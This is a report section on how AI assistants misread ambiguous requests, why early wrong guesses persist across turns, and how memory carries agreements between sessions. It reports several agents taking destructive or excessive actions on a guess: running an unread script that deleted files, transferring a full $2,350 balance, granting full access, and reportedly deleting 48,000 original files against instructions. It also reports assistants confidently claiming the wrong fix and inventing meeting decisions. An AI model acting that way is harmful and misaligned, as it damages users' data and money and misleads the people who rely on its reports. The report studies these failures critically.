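Developers try to limit both errors through published guidelines. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from May 2024, told models to ask rather than guess when a request was very unclear and a user was there to reply. When no user was present, the default was not to ask. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, from January 2026, calls for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but warns against reading requests too literally or assuming too much about what the user really wants. For long tasks that Claude does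 alone, it suggests ways to avoid losing time while waiting, such as making choices that are clear and reversible.

On long tasks, when an assistant asks also matters. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) examined 300 sessions of simulated office work, 100 for each of three models. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In separate tests that supplied missing information at fixed points, details about the goal were most useful about 10% of the way through a task. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through, and Claude 50%. By then, an agent that has misunderstood the goal may have done a lot of work on the wrong thing.

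Asking more often was not associated with greater success. Claude completed 11% of its sessions and GPT-5.2 completed 3%, but the models differ in many ways besides how often they ask. Claude may have asked better questions, but the comparison cannot show whether it did.

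## How a wrong referent becomes confident, misdirected help

An assistant that guesses what the user means instead of asking will sometimes guess wrong. This usually does little harm if the user notices quickly. But a reply about the wrong thing can look just like a good one, so the user and the assistant may both carry on as if they had understood each other.

### One mistake from start to finish

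Suppose the programmer asks "can you fix the second one?" and means the second error underlined in `billing.py`, a misspelt variable name that leaves the tax off some invoices. The assistant's context contains its own list of date functions but nothing from the editor. One of those functions, `shift_zone`, does mishandle daylight saving.

| What happens | Who could notice the mistake |
|---|---|
| The programmer sends a request that fits both the billing error and `shift_zone` | The programmer, by rereading the message next to the assistant's numbered list |
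| The assistant settles on `shift_zone` without mentioning any other reading | The assistant, by considering what else the programmer might be looking at |
| The assistant corrects `shift_zone` and runs the tests, which pass | Nobody, because no test covers the billing error |
| The assistant replies that it has found the bug and fixed it, and that all the tests pass | The programmer, by asking which function it changed |
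| The programmer closes `billing.py` and releases the new version | The programmer, by seeing that the editor still underlines the error |
| A customer complains about an invoice, and the programmer checks the project's history | The programmer, who finds that the assistant never edited `billing.py` |

Everything in the assistant's reply is true of `shift_zone`. The programmer takes it to be about `billing.py`, and its fluency makes this easy to believe. A fluent reply is some evidence that the assistant can fix bugs, but it may be no evidence that it fixed the right one. In terms of odds:

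odds of the right referent after the reply = odds before × P(reply | right referent) / P(reply | wrong referent)

If the assistant would write "Done, all the tests pass" whether it had fixed the billing error or a different bug, the programmer should be no surer than before that it fixed the right one. A reply that mentions daylight saving would reveal the mistake, because the assistant would be very unlikely to mention it after fixing the billing error.

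### Overestimating what is shared

The programmer's mistake was to assume that the assistant could see the editor. Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, calls this common-ground overestimation: someone proceeds as though the other person shared knowledge or assumptions that they do not. It is one of eleven mechanisms that Abbaschian drew from nine fields of research. Three others also apply here:

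- **Encoding ambiguity:** the words allow more than one reading, and the listener chooses one that the speaker didn't intend.
- **Referential misalignment:** the speaker and listener connect the same expression to different things.
- **Repair failure:** nobody does the checking that would expose the difference.

Abbaschian treats a mechanism as primary if removing it would most directly have prevented the misunderstanding. Here the primary mechanism is probably common-ground overestimation, since a programmer who knew the assistant couldn't see the editor would have named the file.

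People often overestimate how much they have conveyed. In one experiment that Abbaschian cites, participants tapped out familiar tunes and greatly overestimated how often listeners would recognise them. The tappers could imagine the melody, but the listeners heard only taps. Similarly, "the second one" seems clear to someone looking at two underlined errors.

Whether anyone notices a misunderstanding depends partly on what each side can see. In a recorded conversation, a mother asked Claire to "switch that off", meaning the television, but Claire thought she meant the oven alarm. The mother corrected her in the next turn. At Tenerife airport in 1977, a pilot radioed that his aircraft was "at takeoff", meaning that it had begun its takeoff run. The controller thought it was waiting at the takeoff position and could not see the runway through the fog. The aircraft hit another one, and 583 people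 died.

Users may also be less inclined to correct a machine. Abbaschian describes a 2016 study by Corti and Gillespie in which people talked with a program, either through a text interface or through a person who spoke the program's words. They made fewer attempts to clear up misunderstandings when they used the text interface, and fewer still when they knew a program had produced the words. Programs were much weaker then, so the effect may differ with today's assistants.

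### Hidden misunderstandings between people

People also misunderstand each other without noticing, and the MapTask dialogues described earlier give a rough idea of how often. In these dialogues, a "giver" guides a "follower" whose map differs slightly, and neither can see the other's map. The original labels identified landmarks by name, so if the giver's map had two parked vans and the follower's had one, the labels could not show when the two people meant different vans.

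Li, Gatt and Poesio (2025), in *Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue*, relabelled all 128 dialogues, recording separately which landmark the speaker meant and which one the listener understood. These are the labels that the later gaze study used. GPT-5 did the labelling, with access to both maps and the transcript. For each of about 13,000 expressions, it identified the speaker's landmark and then answered up to five questions:

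1. Does the expression only ask whether something exists, as in "Do you have a parked van?"
2. Does the dialogue show how the listener took it?
3. Did the listener respond without signalling a problem, such as by saying "Pardon?"
4. Did the listener connect it to a particular landmark?
5. Was that landmark missing from the listener's own map, so that they had to imagine it?

The answers and the two landmarks determine the state of each expression.

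| State | Meaning | Expressions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Both people have the same landmark in mind | 9,435 | 72.1% |
| Pending | The listener has not yet settled on a landmark, or the dialogue does not show which one | 3,403 | 26.0% |
| Misunderstood | They have different landmarks in mind, and both think they have understood | 239 | 1.8% |

Some landmarks had different names on the two maps, such as "old mill" and "mill wheel". Li and colleagues counted these as the same landmark if they were in the same place. Before this adjustment, 7.1% of the expressions counted as misunderstood.

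The rate depended heavily on how the maps differed.

| Difference between the maps | Expressions | Misunderstood |
|---|---|---|
| Two landmarks with the same name on the giver's map, one on the follower's | 956 | 12.0% |
| Landmark missing from one map | 2,878 | 3.2% |
| Same landmark, different name | 914 | 1.4% |
| No difference | 8,333 | 0.2% |

Differences in number caused almost half of the misunderstandings, although they affected only 7% of the expressions. A follower can say when a landmark is missing, but a follower whose map shows only one parked van finds something that fits the description and has no reason to suspect that another exists. The maps also made this mistake likely, because the van shown only on the giver's map was closer to the route.

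In one dialogue, the giver had two vast meadows and meant the lower one, while the follower had only the upper one. The follower asked "a vast meadow?" and the giver confirmed it, but the name fitted both, so the exchange did not reveal the difference. The follower then described the meadow as just below the blacksmith's, and the giver accepted that location, which put both of them on the upper meadow. Later the giver mentioned the lower meadow again, and the follower could not find it.

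The 1.8% figure is uncertain. When Li and colleagues checked 504 expressions by hand, 5.6% had at least one labelling error, which is more than the share of misunderstandings. GPT-5 could see both maps, which may have led it to overestimate how much each person knew. In one dialogue, it initially missed that the giver had confused the start of the route with the finish. Any labeller would also struggle to detect a misunderstanding that left no trace in the conversation, so the real rate may be higher.

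As with the two meadows, the programmer can see two things that could be "the second one", but the assistant can see only one of them.

### Vague words in meetings

Assistants that answer questions about meetings often have to interpret words like "this" after the speaker has gone. Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-as-Search*, looked for mistakes by three models, using transcripts of 20 product design, research and parliamentary meetings. They didn't use a fixed set of questions. Instead, a group of AI agents searched for questions that the models would answer badly:

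1. A planner reviewed earlier results and chose which kinds of reasoning to test next, such as remembering who said what. It never saw the transcript.
2. A generator wrote questions of those kinds that a participant might plausibly ask.
3. A checker rejected questions that the transcript could not answer or that sounded unnatural.
4. The model under test answered.
5. An evaluator, which did not know why the question had been chosen, scored the answer from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the transcript and for completeness. A score of 3 or less on either counted as a failure.

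Each search ran for 20 rounds of up to ten questions. Together, the searches found 1,049 failures, which a language model sorted into eight categories.

| Category | What the assistant does | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident paraphrase | Turns vague or ambiguous words into a definite claim | 27.3% |
| Unjustified quantification | Gives an exact number or complete list without support | 16.9% |
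| Wrong speaker | Attributes a remark to someone else | 16.0% |
| Overstated decision | Presents a tentative discussion as settled | 13.4% |
| Invented action item | Reports a task, owner or deadline that nobody agreed | 10.4% |
| Wrong order of events | Misreports who spoke first or when something happened | 8.6% |
| Wrong reason | Misreports why someone held a view | 4.0% |
| Unsupported list of participants | Names or counts people without evidence | 3.3% |

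These percentages are shares of the failures found, so the 27.3% in the first row is not the rate at which assistants misinterpret vague remarks. GPT-5.2-chat failed on 5.2% of the questions, GPT-4.1 on 10.1% and GPT-4.1 mini on 15.3%, but these rates come from searches designed to find failures. In a comparison on five transcripts, the full search produced failures on 7.1% of questions, compared with 2.9% for a version that chose the kinds of reasoning at random.

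Overconfident paraphrase made up 29.4% of the strongest model's failures and 28.3% of the weakest model's. But the strongest model failed much less often, so these figures imply that it made this mistake on about 1.5% of questions, compared with 4.3% for the weakest.

The category covers more than wrong referents, since it includes vague descriptions such as "too great" as well as words like "this". As an example of a wrong referent, a team might discuss a battery and a button, and someone might say "let's drop this". If the assistant wrongly reported that the team had dropped the battery, a reader who missed the meeting would have little reason to doubt it.

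When an assistant overstates a decision or invents an action item, it reports an agreement that the participants never made. This is an example of false common ground, and the error could spread if colleagues acted on the report.

The evaluator also made mistakes. In a separate test, 85% of the answers it flagged were real failures according to the reference ratings. That share may have been lower in the searches, where failures were probably less common.

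### When the assistant acts on its guess

People can check a mistaken answer about a meeting against the transcript, but an agent that operates a computer may delete a file before anyone sees its mistake. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 90 tasks in a simulated desktop computer. Thirty were ambiguous or left out important details. The others involved harmful content, or goals that were contradictory or impossible.

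A judge model read each agent's reasoning and actions and recorded whether the agent intended to do something undesirable in pursuit of the goal, and whether it fully carried this out. Human reviewers checked 16 ambiguous runs and agreed with the judge on all of them. The researchers also repeated the tests with an instruction to pause before each step and consider whether to proceed. The table covers only the 30 ambiguous tasks.

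| Model | Intended | Carried out | Intended, told to reflect | Carried out, told to reflect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 57% | 47% | 20% | 17% |
| Computer-Use-Preview | 60% | 40% | 53% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63% | 37% | 47% | 23% |
| o4-mini | 77% | 60% | 67% | 40% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 77% | 17% | 63% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77% | 20% | 90% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 57% | 40% | 33% |
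| GPT-5 | 87% | 50% | 73% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 57% | 77% | 47% |
| Average | 74% | 43% | 59% | 29% |

The two smallest models, Llama and Qwen, rarely completed the undesirable action, but Shayegani and colleagues attribute this to limited ability rather than better judgement. The reflection prompt helped Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 most. It did not reduce GPT-5's rate of carrying out these actions, which went from 50% to 53%, a difference of one task.

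These rates don't measure how often agents make such mistakes in ordinary work, because Shayegani and colleagues tried out tasks on several agents and kept only the tasks that reliably produced the behaviour. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

One task closely resembles the MapTask problem. The user says there should be a script in the current directory that tidies up files and asks the agent to run it, but the directory contains two scripts. Agents often chose one by its name and ran it without reading it, which deleted all the files. They could have avoided this without asking the user, because opening both scripts would have shown what each one did.

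In another task, the instruction didn't make clear how much money to transfer or which account to use. GPT-4.1 decided both on its own and transferred the entire $2,350 in the current account. In a third, it shared notes with someone the user barely knew and left the permission at the default, "Full Access". The account is a referent the agent had to identify, while the amount and the permission are missing details. In all three tasks, the agent filled a gap and acted on the result before the user could object.

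### Whether stated confidence warns the user

An assistant could say how sure it is, but its confidence covers only the readings it has considered. Suppose that, given everything on the programmer's screen, the chances are 45% for `shift_zone`, 5% for `format_date` and 50% for the billing error. An assistant that doesn't know about the billing error divides the probability between the other two:

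0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 90%

The assistant would honestly report 90% confidence in a guess that is wrong more than half the time. Abbaschian says more generally that being uncertain is different from misunderstanding, and that a listener can be nearly certain of the wrong meaning.

The user may also misread what the confidence is about. "I'm confident that this fixes the bug" could be a fair assessment of the edit to `shift_zone`, but the programmer would take it as reassurance about `billing.py`.

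An assistant's doubts are of little use if it expresses them too late for the user to respond. In one of the contradictory tasks, the user asked the agent to protect confidential files by giving everyone full access to them. Prompted to consider safety, o4-mini wrote that this was insecure, suggested a safer setting and described what to do if the user still wanted to proceed. But it typed the command for full access in the same step.

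A general warning such as "I may have misunderstood" doesn't show the programmer what to check. If it appears on every reply, the programmer also can't use it to tell good guesses from bad ones.

### Naming the assumed referent

The assistant could instead say how it interpreted the request: "I took 'the second one' to be `shift_zone`, from my list of date functions. I can't see your editor." The programmer can compare this with what they meant. Saying that it can't see the editor also corrects the assumption that caused the mistake.

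Naming the referent after choosing it does not make the choice more accurate, but it makes a mistake easier to notice. If *p* is the chance that the assistant chose the wrong thing and *d* is the chance that the user notices, the chance of a hidden mistake is

*p* × (1 − *d*)

Suppose the assistant is wrong on 20% of requests. If it replies only "Done" and users notice a quarter of the mistakes, 15% of requests end in an unnoticed mistake. If it names the function and users notice 90% of the mistakes, only 2% do. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how an assistant can become more reliable to work with even if its guesses don't improve. Abbaschian similarly argues that read-back, in which a listener repeats what they understood, helps people detect misunderstandings without reducing the number that arise.

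The gaze-selection experiment described earlier gives some evidence that this works, since participants ended up with the right object more often after hearing what the software had selected. But some descriptions misled them, so descriptions have to be accurate and easy to understand.

The assistant's description also has to rule out the other possibilities. "I've fixed the second one" would work no better than "a vast meadow?" did in the MapTask dialogue, and "I've fixed the second error" might be just as ambiguous if both files have errors. Naming the function and the file and briefly describing the problem would usually be enough.

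Naming the referent afterwards may be enough when the user can easily undo an edit. The rule for when to ask implies that, before a deletion or a bank transfer, the assistant should name the referent and wait for a reply, which makes the statement a clarifying question.

An assistant can name the right target and still run a command that affects something else. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) describes a developer who told a Claude Code agent in September 2026, "Only modify the copy, don't touch the original". The agent reportedly deleted about 48,000 of the original files in 103 seconds. Cross and SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* both attribute the deletion to junctions, which are folders that link to other folders. Cross notes that nobody has independently verified the developer's account.

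The developer's words were clear, and a reply saying "I'll change only the copy" would have sounded right. To catch this kind of mistake, the software would have to follow every link and show the user where the files actually are before deleting them.

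## Why a wrong interpretation persists after the user corrects it

Suppose the programmer notices that the assistant changed `shift_zone` and writes "No, I meant the error in `billing.py`." The transcript now includes the correction, but it still contains the earlier reply, which explains daylight saving and reports that the tests pass. The model processes all of this when it writes the next reply. It may look for a fault in how `billing.py` handles time zones, although the real fault is a misspelt variable name. This may be one reason corrections tend to cluster in chat logs.

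### One instruction in several pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested what happens when a request arrives bit by bit. They took instructions from existing benchmarks and split each one into pieces they call shards. The first piece gives the overall aim, and each of the others adds a detail. One maths problem becomes roughly this:

- How long will Jay need to get ready for a snowball fight?
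- Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour.
- Jay wants 60 of them.
- Two melt every 15 minutes.

After the third piece, the answer seems to be three hours. The fourth changes it to five, because eight snowballs melt every hour and Jay gains only 12 an hour. An assistant that had already answered "three hours" might adjust that answer instead of starting over. It could reason that 24 snowballs melt in three hours and that replacing them takes another 1.2 hours, for a total of 4.2 hours. This ignores the snowballs that melt during the extra time.

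GPT-4o mini played the user. It had the whole instruction and revealed at most one piece of it per message, choosing the piece that best fitted the assistant's last reply. The assistant had no warning that details would be missing. A program scored every answer the assistant attempted, and the best one counted. The conversation ended when an answer was right or the pieces ran out.

For comparison, each model also received the original instruction in one message and, separately, all the pieces in one message. Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on six tasks, with about 100 instructions per task and ten runs of each, totaling more than 200,000 conversations. The table shows GPT-4.1's average scores out of 100.

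| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calls to other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| School maths | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries of documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all models and tasks, revealing the instruction one piece per message lowered scores by an average of 39% compared with giving the original instruction. When all the pieces were in one message, models kept 95% of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the drop.

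### Aptitude and unreliability

A lower average can mean that a model has become worse at a task or that its results vary more. Laban and colleagues separated the two by running each instruction ten times. Aptitude is the 90th percentile of the ten scores, which is roughly how well the model does on a good run. Unreliability is the gap between good and bad runs:

*A* = *P*<sub>90</sub>  and  *U* = *P*<sub>90</sub> − *P*<sub>10</sub>

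These made-up scores show how the same fall in the average can come from either.

| Case | Ten scores | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole instruction at once | Ten of 90 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| In pieces, with lower aptitude | Ten of 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| In pieces, with lower reliability | Six of 90, four of 15 | 60 | 90 | 75 |

The real results were closer to the last row. Aptitude fell by about 16% (15% in the paper's opening figure), while unreliability rose by 112%. Good and bad runs of the same split instruction differed by about 50 points on average.

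The scoring exaggerates this contrast. Four of the six tasks award only 0 or 100, so a model's aptitude on an instruction stays at 100 even if it goes from solving it in all ten runs to solving it in two. The result still shows that models often remain able to solve the problem, which is why a second attempt can work.

Making the model's word choice less random did not help much. At the least random setting, GPT-4o's unreliability was 2.8 with the original instruction and about 30 when the instruction was split into one piece per message. A small difference in an early reply can still change the rest of the conversation.

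### How an early guess shapes later replies

Laban and colleagues found several signs that models build on their own guesses. In the Python and maths tasks, conversations scored 30.9 on average when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, compared with 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. This comparison may overstate the harm of answering early, because a right answer ends the conversation, so a successful first attempt may be counted in the last fifth however soon it came.

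Answers also got longer as the conversation went on. Even when the final Python program was correct, it was 27% longer than a correct program written from the original instruction, which suggests that the model kept adding to old code instead of starting again. In the summary task, where the user supplied documents in batches, models neglected the middle ones. After eight messages, 20% of citations were to documents from the last message and 8% were to documents from the second.

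### Newer models

Laban later repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the drop in accuracy shrank from 39% to 33%, with some models losing only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. However, the two figures use different baselines. The 39% is relative to accuracy on the original instruction, while the 33% is relative to accuracy when all the pieces of the split instruction are given in one message. On the newer baseline, the first drop would have been about 36%, so the improvement may be only about 3 points rather than 6.

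*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, September 2026) used the same instructions and scored only the final answer. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points out of 100, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, and the weakest of the five models, Qwen3-14B, lost 22.4. These are point differences, so they are not comparable with the percentages above.

Researchers disagree about whether better training can solve the problem. Liu, Zhu and Feng (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that larger models and more training cannot close the gap on their own, because the conversation itself is ambiguous. They propose a separate "mediator" that rewrites the user's messages as explicit instructions. *Found in Conversation* (2026), however, trained five models using their own behaviour on complete instructions and concluded that this could largely close the gap. Ambiguity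 also cannot fully explain the failures in Laban and colleagues' test, because the models have all the information by the last message and usually succeed when they receive the same information at once.

### How realistic the test is

One objection to the experiment is that its user was simulated. The simulated user added something new in every message, never changed its mind and always ended up giving all the necessary details. Laban and colleagues call the experiment a stress test rather than a measurement of ordinary conversation. They argue that it probably underestimates the problem, since real users can be confused, inconsistent or frustrated. This is plausible but untested. The simulated user also rarely told the assistant that it was wrong, so the experiment mostly shows how models handle new details rather than explicit corrections.

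The simulated user could also garble the instruction. Laban and colleagues inspected conversations by hand and judged about 98% of them valid. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026), which reused the test, found that the rewording sometimes changed or omitted a detail. Among the instructions GPT-5 mini failed most often, these errors made 3 of 23 maths problems and 6 of 25 Python problems unfair. The share is probably lower among all instructions.

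Another objection is that people don't give requirements in such small pieces. Laban and colleagues edited the pieces by hand to sound natural, and they tested 31 instructions split into two to eight pieces. Both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less reliable with only two. These instructions were unusually complex, though, and the models might still handle simpler ones reliably when they are split in two.

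### Removing the assistant's replies

If the assistant's old replies cause the problem, the software could leave them out. Li and colleagues tested this by replacing every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged", keeping the user's messages the same, and having the model write its final answer again. On tasks with right-or-wrong answers, this corrected 50.9% of the wrong answers but made 14.7% of the right ones wrong. Because more answers had been right than wrong, the average score over all tasks rose by only 2.7 points. Scores rose by 22 points on tasks that involved calling other software and fell by 13 on Python tasks.

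Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. Some of these improvements were probably luck, since each conversation had several chances to improve and the models' answers varied between runs. In a smaller test that allowed for this, replacing a reply raised scores by 8.5 points more than running the model again. The harmful replies were not consistently the most recent ones, so a rule of always dropping the last answer would not reliably remove them.

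In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) studied real conversations, mostly about subjects such as coding, science and writing. Four models, including GPT-5.2, answered each message with different amounts of the conversation history, and GPT-5 judged the answers.

| History the model received | Quality compared with the full transcript |
|---|---|
| User's messages and a one-sentence summary of each reply | Often better |
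| Only the last message and reply | Often about the same |
| User's messages only | Slightly worse |
| Nothing | Much worse |

About 36% of the later messages made sense on their own, which partly explains why so much of the history was unnecessary.

The old replies sometimes caused errors in new ones. In one conversation, a user asked for code using UMAP, a method for plotting complex data, and later wrote "use t-SNE instead", naming another method. The model kept a setting from the UMAP code that caused a bug in the new version. Without the old reply in its context, it wrote correct code. Huang and colleagues call this kind of problem context pollution, and a judge model found it in 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2 (14.3%). The most common type was "intent override", in which the model follows an earlier reply instead of the user's latest instruction.

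Huang and colleagues tested whether long transcripts alone were responsible by replacing the old replies with unrelated text of the same length. The repeated mistake disappeared in all 96 cases they retested. But a model cannot repeat a mistake that is no longer in its context, so this result was almost guaranteed. It shows that the content of the replies matters, but not how often a long history causes other errors.

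### When the next request needs an old reply

One user in these conversations asked for citations and then wrote "The second one is not working." The list of citations appears only in the assistant's reply, so deleting that reply would leave "the second one" with nothing to refer to. "Shorten the third paragraph" has the same problem if the assistant wrote the paragraph.

*Agentic Context Management* calls a message referential if it refers to something in the assistant's earlier replies. A message is self-contained if the user's messages so far provide enough information to answer it. Removing old replies can help with self-contained messages, but it also removes what referential messages refer to.

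Its method, AC3, tries to remove the mistakes without losing everything else. Before the assistant replies, a separate model does the following:

1. It reads only the user's messages and any system prompt, and writes a specification of what the user wants.
2. It compares the assistant's earlier work with this specification and lists what fits and what conflicts.
3. If it finds a conflict, it replaces the conversation with the specification, a description of the work that fits, and the user's latest message.

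This third step is called a reset. Other versions of AC3 add the analysis to the existing transcript or have a model rewrite the transcript. The table shows GPT-5.4's scores with resets on three kinds of task.

| Task | Full transcript | User's messages only | AC3 with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in pieces | 60.4 | 74.5 | 77.2 |
| Maths and code with a simulated user | 55.0 | 60.0 | 62.5 |
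| Phone support using software tools | 68.4 | 0.0 | 57.9 |

The first row uses instructions chosen for their difficulty. On an unselected set of 107 database problems, GPT-5.4 mini scored 56.1% with the full transcript, 69.2% with only the user's messages and 75.7% with AC3. The results in the second row differ by at most three problems out of 40. In the third row, the assistant needed the results of earlier tool calls, and without them it repeated its checks until it ran out of steps. AC3 avoided this failure but did not beat the full transcript.

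The model doing the analysis could also repeat the assistant's mistake. When it was given the old replies while writing the specification, accuracy in one version of AC3 fell from 80% to 40% on maths and from 53% to 11% on Python. Using the full transcript without any analysis gave 60% and 16%. Telling the model to rely only on the user's requirements did not bring accuracy back up to the original levels, so AC3 withholds the replies from the first step. These were single runs on about 20 problems each, but the drops are large.

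AC3 is less selective than its steps suggest. In a test of 66 passages from old replies, a reset kept only five and discarded all the useful ones. The researchers also did not measure how well the first step works when the thing the user refers to appears only in an assistant reply. If the user says "shorten the third paragraph", the specification could record that the user wants a shorter paragraph, but the paragraph itself would have to survive the second step.

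On real chats, GPT-5 mini rated AC3's replies above those based on the full transcript in 83.8% of comparisons. But when three other models judged one set of replies, they rated simply removing the old replies from the transcript above AC3's resets.

### Condensing the history

*MT-OSC* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) shortens the transcript instead. After every four exchanges, a model condenses them in the background, following worked examples of what to keep word for word and what to drop. A simple rule, the "Decider", prevents this when the user has supplied a lot of text and the assistant's replies overlap heavily, because condensing might then lose something important.

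MT-OSC condensed the conversation history by up to 72%. On split maths problems, the average history fell from 1,260 tokens to 354, while accuracy changed from 83.5% to 84.8%. Across the ten datasets, the reduction in length was statistically significant but the change in performance was not. On database queries, accuracy rose by 2.5 points, but the average history shrank by only one token, so condensing probably had little to do with that gain.

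*Agentic Context Management* re-created MT-OSC and found that it changed only 6 of 107 short database conversations. Condensing more often made the results worse. A faithful summary can also preserve a misunderstanding. In a related test, a model that was not told to look for errors flagged no assistant errors in its 340 conversation summaries. MT-OSC may still be useful in long chats, where it saves computation, but these results give little reason to expect it to correct a wrong referent.

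### Prompting the assistant to recover

Kim, Nam and colleagues (2026) add to the context instead of removing from it. Their method, ReIn, is for customer-service agents whose model and system prompt the company doesn't want to change. A second model checks the conversation for known problems, such as "this" or "that" without a clear referent. If it finds one, it inserts recovery instructions into the agent's reasoning before the agent acts.

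The researchers created 588 test situations from 98 airline and retail conversations. Half involved ambiguous or contradictory requests, and the other half requests the agent could not fulfil. For an ambiguous request, success meant filing an internal error report and eventually doing what the user wanted. Without ReIn, agents almost never succeeded on ambiguous requests. ReIn raised success rates substantially, including for kinds of error its instructions didn't mention.

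That near-zero baseline is weak evidence of whether the agents could work out what "this" meant. To succeed, an agent had to file an error report, a step that Kim and colleagues had introduced and the agent's system prompt did not call for. An agent that asked the user, found the right booking and changed it would still fail if it filed no report. The experiment shows that an inserted note can make an agent follow a recovery procedure, but it doesn't separately measure how often the agent identifies the right referent.

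### What the user can do

Laban and colleagues advise users to start a new conversation when an assistant gets lost, and to put all their requirements in the first message. Their tests of two models support this. The table shows average scores on four tasks.

| How the user gives the details | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| One piece per message | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One new piece per message, repeating all the earlier ones | 65.3 | 61.8 |
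| One piece per message, then all of them again at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |
| All the pieces in the first message of a new chat | 90.9 | 84.4 |

In the last two rows, the model receives a complete list of requirements, but in the third row it also has its old replies, and GPT-4o scores 14 points lower. Telling GPT-4o that details might be missing and that it could ask questions raised its score by only about one point.

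The researchers suggest having the assistant write the summary for the new chat. This saves effort, but judging by the AC3 results, an assistant that can see its old replies may put its misunderstanding into the summary. The user should therefore check the summary or write a short one themselves. The programmer could start again with "In `billing.py`, fix the misspelt variable that leaves the tax off some invoices. Don't change `shift_zone`."

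A new chat also loses anything useful the assistant wrote, so a user who wants to shorten the third paragraph of a draft or discuss the second item in a list needs to paste the text in. Starting a new chat does not undo edits the assistant has already made to files, so the user may need to reverse them first.

Laban and colleagues tested these strategies with simulated users, who never forgot a requirement. A real user may leave one out when starting again, especially if they only discovered it during the first conversation.

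## Carrying common ground from one session to the next

A new chat starts without the assistant's earlier mistakes, but also without anything the user and the assistant had agreed on. If the programmer comes back a week later and writes "handle this one the way we agreed", the assistant needs a record of the agreement. Many assistants therefore save notes from each session and add some of them to the context of later sessions.

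### From conversation to action

Suppose the programmer had agreed that the assistant could correct misspelt variable names without asking, but only in `billing.py`. This agreement must remain intact through three steps before it can guide the assistant.

| Step | What happens | How the agreement can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Software turns parts of the session into stored notes | The note leaves out "only in `billing.py`" |
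| Retrieval | A search picks a few notes for the new request | The search misses the note because it shares no words with the request |
| Action | The model reads the notes and decides what to do | The model reads the restriction and edits another file anyway |

Tao, Zhong and colleagues tested such steps separately in *DyadMem* (2026), using 20 models and generated conversations of about 17 sessions each. The models wrote down only a small part of what the researchers' reference notes contained. When they deleted notes as out of date, about 80% of the deletions were wrong. When the leading models searched a complete set of notes, the first note they found was usually relevant, but they found less than 63% of the notes a question required.

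| Model | Reference notes it wrote down | Right answers with the correct notes | Right answers with its own memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 18.6% | 95.0% | 74.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.4% | 96.3% | 70.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.3% | 85.2% | 42.4% |

Many of the missing notes can't have mattered much, because Kimi K3 answered three-quarters of the questions with less than a fifth of the notes. Gemini wrote down the most but scored lowest of the three, largely because it declined to answer 42% of the questions.

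### Describing something from earlier

A stored record should let the assistant work out which thing the user is describing. *Frame of Reference* (Mohapatra, Charlot and colleagues, 2026) introduces IndiRef, a benchmark that tests this with 400 questions about conversations between two people. Half the questions are about a game in which players in separate rooms describe what they see until they find each other. The other half are about conversations comparing slightly different pictures.

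The questions identify things in four ways:

- **Time:** the clouds in the speaker's last picture.
- **Place:** the animals right above the octopuses.
- **Property:** the chair in the basement with the white staircase.
- **Inference:** something that a player implied but never stated.

In one inference question, a player in a child's room asks whether the other player's room has a "blue comforter and teddy bear". The other says no. Asking this implies that the first player's own room has a teddy bear, but models asked about it later tended to say it did not, apparently because the transcript contains the word "nope".

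The model also has to distinguish between the speakers. A question about the sofa in "the second house that I visited" may have a different answer if "I" is changed to "you".

Mohapatra and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B four kinds of record:

- The full transcript.
- A summary.
- Three chunks of seven consecutive utterances, chosen by a search for passages similar to the question. They tried one search that matched words and one that matched meaning.
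- An ontology, which lists each thing with its properties, its relations to other things and who mentioned it, alongside a log of events. The model splits each question into several searches of this record.

The table shows the percentage of right answers, according to a judge model.

| Record | Time | Place | Property | Inference | Average for pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 32 | 38 | 44 | 20 | 30.5 |
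| Summary | 28 | 26 | 25 | 18 | 17.5 |
| Chunks, matched by words | 24 | 16 | 18 | 26 | 4.5 |
| Chunks, matched by meaning | 20 | 6 | 8 | 24 | 3.0 |
| Ontology | 36 | 34 | 30 | 22 | 16.5 |

The first four columns of figures are for the room game. Each covers 50 questions, so two points is a single question.

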